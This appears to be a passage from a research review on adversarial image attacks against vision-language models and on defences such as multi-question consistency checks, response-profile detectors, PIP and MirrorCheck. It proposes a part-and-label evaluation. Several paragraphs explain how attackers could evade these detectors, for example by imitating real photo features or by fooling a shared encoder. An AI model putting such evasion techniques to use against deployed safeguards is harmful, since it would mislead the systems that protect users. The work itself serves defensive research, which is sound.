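A few experiments test a model with several questions about the same attacked picture. *Replace-then-Perturb* (2024) gives examples in which an ordinary attack on the features changes some answers and leaves others correct. In one, the attack was supposed to replace a laptop, but the model still mentioned the keyboard. A keyboard is part of a laptop, so a defender would look for this kind of mismatch. The paper's own attack first makes a picture in which another object replaces the original and fits its surroundings, then perturbs the photograph toward that picture. The answers then agreed with the replacement, which suggests that the mismatch came from a poorly chosen target and that a more careful attacker can avoid it. The evidence consists of only four illustrated examples.

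*V-Attack* (2025) describes questions about an object's position, function and type that don't name the object. For a cat on a sofa, one question is what the soft cushion is supporting. The right answer to each question is "a cat", so they test the label rather than parts such as the ears or tail. *ADVEDM* (2025) presents attacks that remove or add one object in a model's account of a scene and preserve the rest, so questions about the surroundings would reveal little about the attack.

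Other researchers use several questions as a defence. Instead of asking "What is this?", *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) asks separately whether each of 20 classes is present and adds some context about each class. This reduced the loss of accuracy under attack by about 10% on one image collection and 20% on ImageNet. *PDA* (2026) rephrases the question in several ways, breaks it into smaller questions and combines the answers. It corrects some errors about food, clothing colour and daylight, because the attack changes the answers to some phrasings but not to most.

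Both defences rely on the attack being incomplete. If the perturbation changes the features so thoroughly that the model answers every question as if the image showed a bird, the majority answer is wrong too. *MM-R³* (2024), a study of whether models give consistent answers, notes more generally that consistency is separate from correctness and does not guarantee robustness.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, give the best numbers on how complete the change is. They compare a picture's CLIP features with 70 general texts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. They then train a small network to detect attacks from 43 numbers, which they compute from these similarities and their stability when the picture is slightly shifted or blurred. The attacker changed the label by targeting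 only the class names. When the network had trained on the same kind of attack, its AUC was between 0.91 and nearly 1, so the perturbations left clear traces in the similarities to the general texts.

When the attacker took the detector into account, the average AUC was 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10. That is well above chance, so a check that shares an encoder can still be useful, but it would miss many attacks or raise many false alarms. The attacks in the main tests also didn't try to imitate the features of a real photograph, as M-Attack does. A bicycle photo that M-Attack has given a bird's features should produce much the same 43 numbers as an ordinary photo of a bird.

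A defender can also look beyond the model's answers. *PIP* (2024) asks an irrelevant yes/no question and examines the model's internal attention pattern, which differs between clean and attacked pictures. *MirrorCheck* (2024) gives the model's caption to an image generator and compares the generated picture with the original. If the model captions the bicycle as "bird", the generator draws a bird, which should look nothing like the input. But if the attacker has also fooled the image encoder used for the comparison, the bicycle and the generated bird will have similar features and the attacked picture will pass the check. The comparison should therefore use a different encoder, for the same reason that UnMask benefits from a separate part detector.

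### Scoring the label and the parts together

None of these experiments scored a model's answers about both the label and the parts on the same attacked images. Photographs from Part-ImageNet or PASCAL-Part would suit such a test, because people have already marked the visible parts. For each photograph, researchers would ask the model what the object is, whether it has each part of its true class, and whether it has each part of the attacker's target class.

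Researchers would have to ask about the label and each part in separate conversations. A language model that has just output "bird" may confirm a beak because birds have beaks, whatever the image features contain. Testing the model on unperturbed pictures of bicycles without saddles would show how often it makes this kind of guess.

The experiment would need at least three attacks at the same budgets: one on the label answer alone, one that imitates the features of a real photograph of the target class, and one on the label and part answers together. The researchers would run each attack with access to the encoder and again by transfer, and would also test random noise of the same size. The main result would be how often the part answers also fit the false label when an attack changes the label, because a consistency check would miss those cases. If this were rare for the first attack but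 common for the other two, the part answers would have survived the first attack only because it wasn't designed to change them.
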